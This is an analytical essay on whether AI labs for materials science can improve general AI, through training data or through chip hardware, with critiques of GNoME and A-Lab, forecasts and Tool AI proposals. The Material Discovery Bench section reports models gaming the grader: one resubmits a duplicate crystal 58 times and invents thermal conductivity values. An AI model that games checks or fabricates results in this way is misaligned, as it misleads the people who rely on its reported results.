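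Comparing the laboratory and simulated copies would show whether anyone needs a real laboratory for this purpose. The general copy would show what the developer gave up by using laboratory data. That data might improve coding compared with no extra training and still be a poor choice if more coding practice would have improved it further.

All four copies should use the same harness, preferably one that the domain lab did not build. The tests should cover unfamiliar materials, then biology, then less related tasks such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, new maths problems and legal work. The developer should repeat each training run several times, because two runs that differ only in their random starting conditions can produce scores a point or two apart.

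Far transfer is likely to be small, so detecting it takes many attempts. If each copy solves about 40% of the coding tasks, each would need about 9,400 independent attempts (2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.8 / 0.02)²) for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points at the 5% significance level. Giving every copy the same tasks reduces that number, but a benchmark with 70 tasks and one attempt at each would reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more.

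Giving both copies equal compute still favors the laboratory copy, because it ignores the cost of the robots, furnaces and technicians. A general lab deciding what to buy would also want a comparison in which the general copy gets extra compute worth as much as the experiments cost. Recorded experiments also can't test the part of the founders' argument about choosing what to try next. To test that, the laboratory copy would have to propose new experiments and wait for the results.

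Periodic could first run a much simpler test, comparing Neon with its base model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the same harness. If Neon scored higher, that would not prove that the measurements were responsible, because Neon also trained on literature and code. A lower score would suggest that the specialised training had somewhat reduced the model's general ability.

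## How much a laboratory can teach, and how fast

Even if training on measurements improves general models, laboratories may produce too few measurements to matter soon. A simple software test takes about a second, while one heating cycle at Berkeley's newest robotic laboratory for solid materials takes 21 hours on average, long enough to run the test about 75,000 times. The experimental results are also more likely to be wrong than the test's, as several well-known discovery claims have shown.

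### The bottleneck argument

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), Duraisamy argues that intelligence often isn't the main limit on solving a problem. Suppose an AI agent spends three hours deciding what to make and the furnace then takes 21 hours to make it. An infinitely fast agent would shorten each 24-hour round by only an eighth. A cleverer agent might need fewer rounds, but that depends on how much it can learn from each one.

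In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. Narayanan's slides on the subject separate the invention of a method from its use in products and the spread of those products. In *Could AI slow science* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the numbers of papers and researchers have grown enormously without a matching rise in breakthroughs. AI could make this worse by helping people write more papers.

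These are good reasons to expect new materials to reach the public slowly, but they are less relevant to training data, because a model can learn from a failed experiment the same week, even if no product ever comes of it. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, address the domain labs' problem more directly. They argue that data is too scarce and synthesis too complex for materials science to copy the methods that worked for text and images.

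### Eighty-four years of furnace runs

Berkeley's A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for making powders, tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 20.8 a day (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). The chemistry model ether0 trained on 640,730 problems. If each recipe gave one graded problem, A-Lab would need about 84 years to produce that many.

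A newer version of the laboratory is slower. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 352 samples were made and measured in 53 days. At that rate, 640,000 samples would take about 264 years. The robots work in a sealed, nitrogen-filled box because air would ruin the materials, and people still do some of the measurement by hand.

The 84-year figure overstates how much data a developer needs. ether0's problems cover 375 tasks, or about 1,700 each, and A-Lab could produce that many in 82 days. The physics models in *P1* improved after training on only 5,065 problems, about eight months of work for A-Lab. Several changes would also speed up the full set:

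| Arrangement | Time to reach 640,730 problems |
|---|---|
| One A-Lab, one problem per sample | 84 years |
| One A-Lab, ten problems per sample | 8.4 years |
| 20 A-Labs, one problem per sample | 4.2 years |
| One A-Lab that measures 1 candidate in 100, with simulation grading the rest | 10 months |
| 20 A-Labs, ten problems per sample | 5 months |

Adding parallel equipment is the most straightforward change. The newer laboratory has two furnaces that hold six samples each, so it can heat at most about 14 samples a day. Its slowest robotic step, grinding a sample and preparing it for XRD, takes 37 minutes, which would allow about 39 a day. The laboratory could therefore use roughly six furnaces before this step became the limit. The measurement itself is quick, since a benchtop machine can complete a useful scan in under five minutes, according to MIT DMSE Breakerspace's *Malvern Panalytical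 Aeris Research XRD*.

Combinatorial methods, which can put many compositions on one surface, are faster still and can produce up to about 10,000 materials a day. At that rate, 640,730 materials would take about two months. But each method works only for some kinds of material.

A developer can also write several questions about one sample, such as which compounds formed, how much of each, and which ingredient failed to react. In the extreme case, every question asks which of two recipes worked better, and n samples give n(n − 1)/2 questions. In 55 days, A-Lab could make 1,133 samples, enough for more than 640,730 questions. The target would then be almost meaningless, because the model would still be learning from only 1,133 measurements.

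Reusing results saves furnace time. A-Lab recorded 88 different reactions between pairs of compounds during its run. If a new recipe produced the same intermediate compounds as an earlier one, the software could predict the rest of the reaction and skip the hotter experiments. This cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80% for some targets.

Simulation can provide many more rewards than laboratory measurements, but most of the training signal then comes from the simulator and includes its errors. Measuring one candidate in a hundred in the laboratory would catch some of those errors, particularly if the measured candidates were the ones with the highest simulated scores.

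None of these changes removes the delay between proposing an experiment and seeing its result. If each proposal depends on the last result, a laboratory with 21-hour heating cycles can complete at most about 417 rounds a year. Adding furnaces increases only the number of samples in each round. A model can practise predicting the outcomes of recorded experiments as often as its developer likes, but learning to choose new experiments requires new results. The delay is therefore a serious problem for domain labs, because choosing experiments is the most distinctive skill they hope to teach.

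The companies' current throughput is hard to judge. Lila Sciences invites readers to imagine a thousand research teams working around the clock in every field, but doesn't say how many experiments it runs per day. Periodic has said that its training corpus doubles every month. If that corpus had one problem per sample and started with a month of A-Lab's output, it would pass 640,000 problems after about ten months, but in the last of those months Periodic would need the capacity of about 500 A-Labs. Much of the growth must therefore come from literature, code, simulations or the many data points in each measurement.

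### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported that GNoME had found 2.2 million crystal structures "below the current convex hull". To see what this means, compare a compound with every mixture of other compounds that contains the same elements in the same proportions. Its distance from the hull is

ΔE = E − min Σ xᵢEᵢ,

where E is its energy per atom, Eᵢ is the energy per atom of each compound in the mixture and xᵢ is that compound's share of the atoms. If ΔE is zero or negative, the compound should be stable at absolute zero. After comparing the new structures with one another as well, DeepMind listed 384,870 as stable.

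Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, welcomed the approach but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They looked through the first 250 entries in a smaller GNoME collection, then picked ten at random from the large one. All ten had a recognisable relative among known crystals. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the entries had such relatives, a random ten would all have them less than 5% of the time. A new composition in a familiar structure can still be a new compound, so this result weakens the claim of novelty without refuting it. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 41,667 entries, about 11% of the collection, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium.

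Their most important objection concerns disorder. GNoME predicts that terbium and samarium, two very similar metals, will occupy separate positions in one crystal. In a furnace they would almost certainly mix at random. When equal amounts of two elements mix at random over a set of positions, the disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt). If separating the elements lowers the energy by less than that, the disordered crystal is more stable. A calculation at absolute zero omits this term.

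### A-Lab's 41 compounds

The same month, Szymanski and colleagues, including Periodic's co-founder Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They reported that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They examined 43 claimed products, including two that needed human help. A-Lab had classed 36 of these as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in the analysis of 35:

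| Error | Compounds affected (out of 36) |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted ordering, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Five of the compounds were mixed oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal. Chemists had reported disordered versions of them in the 1980s, and they are closely related to Naples yellow, an ancient Egyptian pigment. XRD could hardly have detected the predicted ordering in some of them, because X-rays scatter from electrons, and neutral atoms of indium, tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons (49, 50 and 51).

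For another target, Mg₃NiO₄, a chemist can check whether the sample was the predicted ordered crystal. That crystal should produce a peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern had none. The repeating unit of the sample's crystal was 4.203 ångströms wide. Magnesium oxide measures 4.214 and the corresponding form of nickel oxide 4.172, so a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel should measure 0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.203. The sample was almost certainly that mixture, which chemists had studied for years.

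In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 successes from 57 targets. The correction and the critique are more compatible than they seem, because A-Lab counts a partially disordered version of its target as a success. A-Lab showed that robots could choose recipes and often make roughly the intended material, but not that they could discover dozens of materials in 17 days.

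In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published a stricter test of database predictions, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They melted ingredients together with an electric arc to try to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Three attempts produced new compounds with an ordered structure that at least one database had predicted. A fourth produced a previously unreported ordered structure instead of the predicted one. Ten produced disordered versions of the predicted structure, and in eleven the material separated into other compounds.

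The success rate depends heavily on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood family, and another that made none of its 15 candidate sulphides and selenides. It would therefore be wrong to apply their own rate of three in 34 to every prediction in GNoME.

### The productivity study that MIT disowned

For a few months, the best-known evidence that AI was speeding up materials research was an economics paper that an MIT doctoral student posted in November 2024. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that scientists at a large US company who used an AI tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

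In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The figures are therefore not evidence either way about whether AI helps materials scientists.

### How a bad check becomes a bad reward

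The problems with GNoME and A-Lab have a common cause, which the MIT case doesn't share. Both systems used an automated check that produced impressive numbers but missed something specialists look for. GNoME's check left out the effect of temperature on disorder. A-Lab's analysis software was much better at finding evidence that the target was present than at ruling out known alternatives.

Errors in checking whether a compound formed matter even more for a company training a model than for a scientific paper. Suppose 5% of a model's proposed compounds form, and the check passes 90% of these but also 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 proposals, it will reward 45 successes and 95 failures, so about two-thirds of the rewards will be mistakes. Reinforcement learning then makes all the rewarded proposals more likely. If the check is most likely to wrongly pass ordered versions of known disordered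 compounds, the model will learn to propose more of them.

A consistent error in a laboratory's measurements does more harm than random noise, which cancels out over many samples. A model trained on those measurements would learn the error, and a faster laboratory would only make it do so sooner.

Fei and colleagues found a subtle case of this problem while searching for compounds with the spinel crystal structure that conduct lithium ions well. One promising sample contained 15% to 30% of a different compound, from a family already known to conduct lithium well. A reward based only on conductivity would have credited the spinel with conductivity that came from the impurity. The AI agents suspected this, and their instructions put the spinel structure first, so they ran several follow-up experiments to remove the impurity. They never managed to remove it and keep the conductivity high.

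Errors in human work can spread in the same way. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, found that chemists had assigned the wrong structure to a compound of lutetium, nickel and tin. The original report placed some tin atoms impossibly close together. The Materials Project, a large public database, nevertheless lists six related compounds in the wrong structure. A model trained on the database will learn the mistake, and will be rewarded for repeating it if its answers are checked against the same database.

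### Better checks and recorded failures

Domain labs can reply that most of these errors are fixable. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing whether known compounds could explain a pattern before claiming a new compound. *Dara* (2025) describes software that automates this comparison by considering several explanations of the same XRD pattern. Other instruments can measure which elements are present, and a laboratory can save the slower measurements for its most surprising results.

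A quick filter would also have helped Di Gianluca and colleagues. They used an existing model that estimates, from a compound's formula alone, the probability that its elements will share positions in the crystal. Of the ten targets that came out as disordered versions of the predicted structure, nine had a probability above 50%. The three new compounds that formed as predicted had probabilities of 18% to 20%.

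Recorded failures are another advantage. Only 30% of A-Lab's 353 experiments made their target, leaving about 247 failures of a kind that papers rarely report. Learning from earlier attempts improved A-Lab's results for nine targets, six of which had yielded nothing at first. For example, its first recipes for a calcium iron phosphate went through two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. The software found a route through a different intermediate, with about ten times as much energy available for the final step, and the yield rose by roughly 70%.

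The reasons for failure are also useful training material. Of the 17 targets A-Lab never made, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the products by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. Training on the full record, rather than only the label "failed", could teach a model to grind and heat the products again instead of avoiding those compounds.

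According to 机器之心, Liam Fedus said that Periodic's small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could interpret. This is reasonable evidence that furnaces are not always the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that laboratories can produce enough training data, because a dataset too large for a dozen chemists to read can still be small for a language model.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than critics assume. Çubuk told Latitude Media that ten years ago he would have expected the laboratory to be the biggest expense in a company like Periodic, but that chips for training and simulation have become extremely expensive. If a laboratory costs less than the computers used to train models on its data, building several more is realistic.

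### What autonomous laboratories found in 2026

Recent projects claim less than A-Lab did in 2023 and generally provide better evidence. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material. In 18 experiments, the agent found that the films crystallise only above a sharp temperature threshold and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. The material isn't new, but the finding about how to grow it is more credible because the agent tried to prove itself wrong by testing conditions it expected to fail as well as ones it expected to work.

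*Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Sutherland and Ament, 2026) describes a system that mapped which oxides of bismuth and titanium form under different conditions. The system gives probabilities for which compounds are in a sample, and people can guide its search. The experiments supported an earlier prediction that adding bismuth to titanium dioxide helps prevent an unwanted change in crystal structure.

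When a lithium compound containing manganese and scandium conducted poorly, one of Fei and colleagues' agents found signs of an unreacted ingredient. It raised the furnace temperature from 450 °C to as high as 550 °C, and a slightly different version of the compound conducted about three times as well.

The campaign as a whole is weaker evidence that the agents improved with experience. They had one success in their first 75 samples (1.33%) and four in their last 75 (5.33%). If the true success rate had never changed, a split at least this favourable to the later samples would happen about 18% of the time.

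All of the agents in that campaign ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the experiments did not change its parameters. The agents learned by reading a growing list of earlier results, and they relied less on knowledge from the scientific literature as the list grew. A few hundred experiments may therefore be enough to make a general model useful on one family of materials, even though they would be a very small training set. But the model loses what it learned when the list is removed from its context, so its general ability does not improve.

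## Whether better materials would speed up AI through hardware

A domain lab could also speed up AI through hardware, by finding a material that makes chips faster, cooler or cheaper. Developers could then run more computation for the same money or power, which generally makes models better. But getting a new material from the laboratory into a factory usually takes longer than the most aggressive forecasters expect AI to take to automate its own research.

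### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill set out the general theory in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they describe three feedback loops:

- **Software:** AI systems improve the algorithms and training methods behind the next AI systems.
- **Chip technology:** AI systems design better chips, which do more computation per dollar or per watt.
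- **Chip production:** AI systems and robots build more chip factories, so the world has more chips.

All three loops raise effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. With more of it, developers can run more and better AI researchers, who then start the next round. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the loops could together raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before they hit physical limits. The software loop is the fastest because a developer can start using a better algorithm within days, while new chips and factories take years to design and build.

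New materials mostly improve AI hardware through chip technology, by providing a better insulator, wire or memory cell. They can also increase production if they reduce the number of defective chips.

When AI systems improve the chips they run on, whether progress accelerates depends on how much each doubling of research improves the chips. Suppose chip efficiency H grows with cumulative research R as H = R^r, and AI systems do the research at a speed proportional to H. Doubling R makes research 2^r times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows.

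The history of chips suggests an r of around 5, which is easily enough for acceleration. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while the research effort behind it grew by about 7% a year.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that AI systems do all the research and that research speeds up in proportion to computing power. Better chips don't make a furnace heat faster or a test wafer finish sooner. Delays also weaken the feedback loop. If every new material takes four years to reach production, the AI systems searching for the next one have to run on chips that contain only discoveries at least four years old. The gains then compound slowly, even if researchers work on many materials at once and produce a steady stream of improvements.

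### Why stacked chips need a new insulator

AI chips use a lot of energy to move data between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Manufacturers can shorten the distance by stacking the two, but then heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones. The insulators between the wires, called dielectrics, conduct heat badly.

The temperature difference across a layer is ΔT = q × t / κ, where q is the heat flowing through each unit of area, t is the thickness and κ is the thermal conductivity. Current graphics chips produce about 140 watts per square centimetre, according to 蕃新聞's *Discovered Materials完成900萬美元種子輪融資，加速半導體晶片新材料的應用* (2026), a press release in Chinese. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a κ of about 1.4 watts per metre-kelvin. If all that heat had to cross 10 micrometres of it, the temperature would rise by 10 °C, and ten such layers would add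 100 °C. With a κ of 20, ten layers would add only 7 °C. The actual rise is smaller than these figures because metal wires running through the insulator also carry heat. Chipmakers still want an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, to reduce this temperature rise.

### Material Discovery Bench

Discovered Materials, a start-up with $9 million in seed funding, built Material Discovery Bench to measure how well general models can find such a dielectric. A candidate must have a κ above 20 and a dielectric constant below 10, because a higher dielectric constant slows signals in neighbouring wires and wastes energy. It must also be reasonably stiff and dynamically stable, meaning its atoms return to their places after a small disturbance. The models search with simulation tools in runs of 30 to 100 million tokens, and the company checks candidates with DFT.

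Discovered Materials reports results for seven models:

| Model | New materials per run (by calculation) | Materials with a plausible recipe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0 |

Together the models proposed more than 500 materials, but only one came with a plausible way to make it. Experts in thin films wrote the criteria for judging recipes, and a language model applied them. It found critical flaws in 81% of Sol's recipes, 88% of Fable 5's, 96% of Opus 5's and all of Kimi K3's. Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable route to the intended crystal structure, and some were dangerous. The one plausible recipe was Sol's, but Sol's lower share of critically flawed recipes is better evidence that it is the best model at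 this task. Sol made about 80 of the proposals, so if every proposal had been equally likely to succeed, it would still have had about a one in six chance of producing the only success.

The models also exploited weaknesses in the scoring. In an earlier run, Fable 5 submitted the same crystal 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, and the novelty check didn't detect the duplicates. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity, although it had been told that the grader would recompute the value. Opus 5 submitted one material ten times. OpenAI's models did less of this but sometimes became confused during long runs.

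Finding a crystal that truly meets the benchmark's thresholds may not help much, because promising crystals are less scarce than ways to make them inside a chip. Diamond and aluminium nitride already meet the thresholds for heat and dielectric constant. Chipmakers don't use them throughout a chip mainly because good films of them are hard to grow at temperatures that finished circuitry can survive, roughly 400 °C. The company's founders also say that people in the industry expect most practical films to be amorphous, meaning that their atoms have no regular arrangement. The benchmark left out amorphous materials because they rarely have a κ above 2 or 3.

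Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. In October, EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) still reported one plausible recipe from more than 500 candidates. Co-founder Akash Ramdas said that in three months the company had made new thermal materials that match existing commercial products, according to Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes 9 million seed round* (2026). That is a good sign for the speed of its laboratory work, but matching an existing product doesn't yet make chips better.

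These results suggest that a general model with the right simulators can produce a list of candidate materials without a domain lab, and the models in the table are no longer the newest. A domain lab is more likely to be useful for working out how to make the materials. One plausible recipe in 500 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the lab's records of failed attempts could help. Practice on published recipes might help too, since the general models had no special training for this task.

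Other searches have also produced far more candidates than usable materials. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Inverse Semiconductor Design* (Kilic, Wines and colleagues, 2026) started with nearly 100,000 candidates generated by language models. Using DFT, the researchers found six previously unlisted semiconductors near the threshold for stability, and only one of those was dynamically stable.

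Schock (2026) reports in *1 Mio. Dollar für fünf ungelöste Materialprobleme der KI* that Discovered Materials offered $200,000 in November for a solution to each of five open problems. They include a theory of superconductivity in copper oxides and a method for calculating the structure of the boundary between silicon and its oxide. Frontier models largely failed at these problems in the company's internal tests. Solving the silicon problem would help with a difficulty common to all new dielectrics, whose boundary with the neighbouring material can matter as much as the material itself.

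### What a better dielectric would be worth

Suppose a chip uses 100 units of energy, 60 of them to move data, and a new dielectric allows stacking that cuts the energy for moving data tenfold. The chip would then use 40 + 6 = 46 units for the same work, which is about 2.2 times as much computation per unit of energy (100 / 46). Discovered Materials estimates that stacking would improve the energy used per bit moved by 10 to 100 times, so the tenfold cut is at the low end. The 60% is an assumption, because the company says only that "most energy loss" comes from moving data.

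The result depends more on that share than on how good the material is:

| Share of energy used to move data | Gain from a tenfold cut | Gain from a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× |

Discovered Materials writes that new dielectrics "could unlock 10x chip performance". For energy savings alone to produce that gain, moving data would have to use at least 91% of a chip's energy, even if new materials cut the energy used to move data a hundredfold. This calculation leaves out any speedup from stacking, which could bring data to chips sooner. Ramdas says the human brain is at least 10,000 times more energy-efficient than today's chips. Closing that gap would take about twelve successive 2.2-fold gains.

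How much more AI training a developer could do with 2.2 times as much computation per unit of energy depends on the developer's main constraint. If it is power, the same supply could run 2.2 times as much computation, but the developer would still have to pay for the additional chips. If it is money, and electricity makes up 10% of the cost of computing, cutting the energy bill to 46% of its previous level saves only about 5% of the total.

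### From a laboratory sample to a factory

The best-known change in chip materials took about a decade. A transistor switches when a voltage acts through a thin insulating layer, which for decades was silicon dioxide. By the early 2000s that layer was about five atoms thick and leaked current. Hafnium-based insulators, known as high-k dielectrics, can be thicker with the same electrical effect.

Chemists had long known about hafnium oxide, and chipmakers were studying such materials by the late 1990s. Intel announced working transistors made with them in November 2003 and shipped its first processors with such transistors in November 2007. Making the compound work in a chip was harder than finding it. Intel had to replace the silicon electrode next to the insulator with metal, because silicon and the insulator didn't work well together, and make the combination reliable over hundreds of millions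 of transistors.

IBM shipped chips with copper wiring only a year after announcing the technology in September 1997, but it had already spent more than a decade on the research. That work included finding a barrier to stop copper atoms from drifting into the silicon.

AI could still save a lot of time. Y Combinator, an investor in Discovered Materials, publishes the company's estimate that finding a new chip material takes more than ten years. If finding one takes ten years and getting it into production takes another four, a system that finds it in three months would cut the total from 14 years to a little over four. Making discovery instant after that would save only three more months.

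The table spreads the 2.2-fold gain over two possible delays and compares it with recent trends. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cooling example is hypothetical.

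| Source of gain | Total gain | Time | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dielectric, four-year route | 2.2× | 4 years | 21% |
| New dielectric, ten-year route | 2.2× | 10 years | 8% |
| Better cooling material | 1.1× | 18 months | 7% |
| Energy efficiency of AI chips, recent trend | 1.4× | 1 year | 40% |
| Algorithms, recent trend | 2.8× | 1 year | 180% |

The dielectric would equal a little over two years of ordinary progress in chip efficiency, or about nine months of progress in algorithms. In the four years before it arrived, algorithms would improve 64-fold if the trend continued. The chip trend also already depends on a regular supply of new materials, so a new dielectric might just sustain the 40% annual improvement for longer rather than add its full gain to that trend.

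### Arguments about the delay

Chipmakers have good reasons to adopt new materials slowly. Making a modern chip takes hundreds of steps over about three months, and a new material has to survive every later step. It must also stick to the materials next to it, withstand years of heating and cooling, and not contaminate machines that process other products. A leading factory costs around $20 billion, so a mistake that halts production is very expensive. Taking one material from experiment to production costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Discovered Materials press release.

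Other improvements may also produce similar gains before new materials do. *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other to* (McEachran, 2026) reports that researchers have built a three-layer silicon chip that doesn't overheat. AI can also improve a chip's design without changing its materials. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes Frostbite, a processor that AI agents designed. In tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that the AI had not tuned it for. An AI chip would be much harder to beat than a simple core, but a new design can use existing factories. If several routes lead to similar gains, losing any one of them would slow AI less than the 2.2-fold figure suggests.

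Supporters of the materials route can reply that some useful materials don't have to go inside a transistor. Some changes only replace one chemical with another in a machine the factory already owns. Materials that carry heat from a finished chip to its cooler are even easier to adopt, because a supplier can test them without changing how the chip is made. Downing's *Virginia Tech lab 3D prints a liquid metal composite to guide heat* (2026) describes a laboratory-stage example, a soft silicone in which stretched droplets of gallium and indium improve heat conduction up to 40 times. Cooling materials could plausibly reach data centres within a year or two. Each would probably bring a much smaller gain than a new generation of stacked chips, but the gains could add up.

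Partnerships may help with the harder cases. CuspAI's coalition, which Dina describes as a materials "foundry", includes chip-equipment makers that could rule out an impractical compound before anyone works on it for years. A domain lab that knows from the start which temperatures and machines a factory can use is working on a more useful problem than a lab that looks only for good properties.

### How forecasts treat hardware

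Forecasters disagree about how much the hardware loop matters, and several leave it out. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes research on both hardware and software, and assumes that expanding computing capacity quickly is costly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* instead assumes that the amount of hardware is fixed, in order to answer sceptics who expect slow physical work on chips to hold back AI progress. If software progress can accelerate without more hardware, their objection fails, and very rapid progress doesn't require new materials.

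The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, also concentrates on software. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) leaves out the automation of hardware research and production, and in most of its simulations, most progress towards human-level AI comes from software. Eli Lifland, a co-author, adjusted for this omission in his personal forecast. He wrote that hardware has longer lead times but that "a year might be enough" for it to make a substantial difference. Partly for this reason, he put the chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from 43%. He expects hardware to matter most if software progress can't keep accelerating by itself.

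In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The methods they list extrapolate research judgement, gains in researchers' productivity and the share of research tasks that AI performs, but not the discovery of new materials. If they are right about 2027, a dielectric discovered today would arrive about three years too late to affect that milestone, even on high-k's faster route.

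More computing power might still matter a lot before then. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in computation for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI researchers will keep needing more chips however clever they become, and cheaper computation would directly speed up their work. But for the next year or two, nearly all new computation will come from chip designs already in production, so only cooling materials and small process changes could contribute.

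Better hardware would matter more if AI progress takes longer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute to slow. A material that arrives in 2030 or later could then replace some of the growth that developers had been getting by spending more. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If he is right, a material would have to be close to production already to make much difference. If superintelligence arrives five or ten years later than such forecasts, materials that domain labs find in the next few years could help AI keep improving.

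## Whether science AI can be kept separate from general AI

Some people who fear highly capable general AI hope to get new materials and medicines without it. This is feasible with narrow predictors, such as networks that calculate the energies of crystals. It is much harder with models like Periodic Neon, which start as general language models and keep most of their original abilities. Science AI labs and general AI labs also exchange staff, methods and money, so progress in one can affect the other even when their products have little in common.

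### Three proposals that permit different things

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes the most direct case for a separate path in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. He judges AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability. He worries least about systems that are strong in only one of these, and thinks systems that combine two need careful management. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building systems that are strong in all three. He calls the remaining systems Tool AI. They include AlphaGo, which is very capable at one game, and "passive oracles" that answer questions on any subject but don't act.

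Aguirre argues that science would lose little. Nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, he writes, because the world already has nuclear physicists who would benefit from better tools. AlphaFold supports this, since it transformed protein structure prediction without being able to hold a conversation. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is better, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a loss of control might be permanent. The argument is weaker for people who are already seriously ill.

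Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead propose a "Scientist AI" that could answer questions about any field but would have no goals of its own. They argue that humans could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Besides lacking goals, Scientist AI could act only by giving probabilities.

One part of the system proposes theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. The probability of an answer Y to a question X, given data D, is

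P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D),

where the sum covers every theory T. Suppose a new copper oxide shows no sign of superconductivity. There is a 40% chance that the compound isn't a superconductor and a 60% chance that the furnace didn't finish the reaction. If grinding and reheating the sample would reveal superconductivity 2% of the time under the first theory and 50% under the second, the system's answer is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 31%.

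The same numbers can help a scientist choose an experiment. If reheating fails, the probability of the first theory rises from 40% to 57%. Repeating the resistance measurement would reveal almost nothing, because both theories predict the same result. Bengio and colleagues conclude that scientific discovery doesn't require agents trained by reinforcement learning. They may be right about choosing experiments, but someone or something still has to carry them out.

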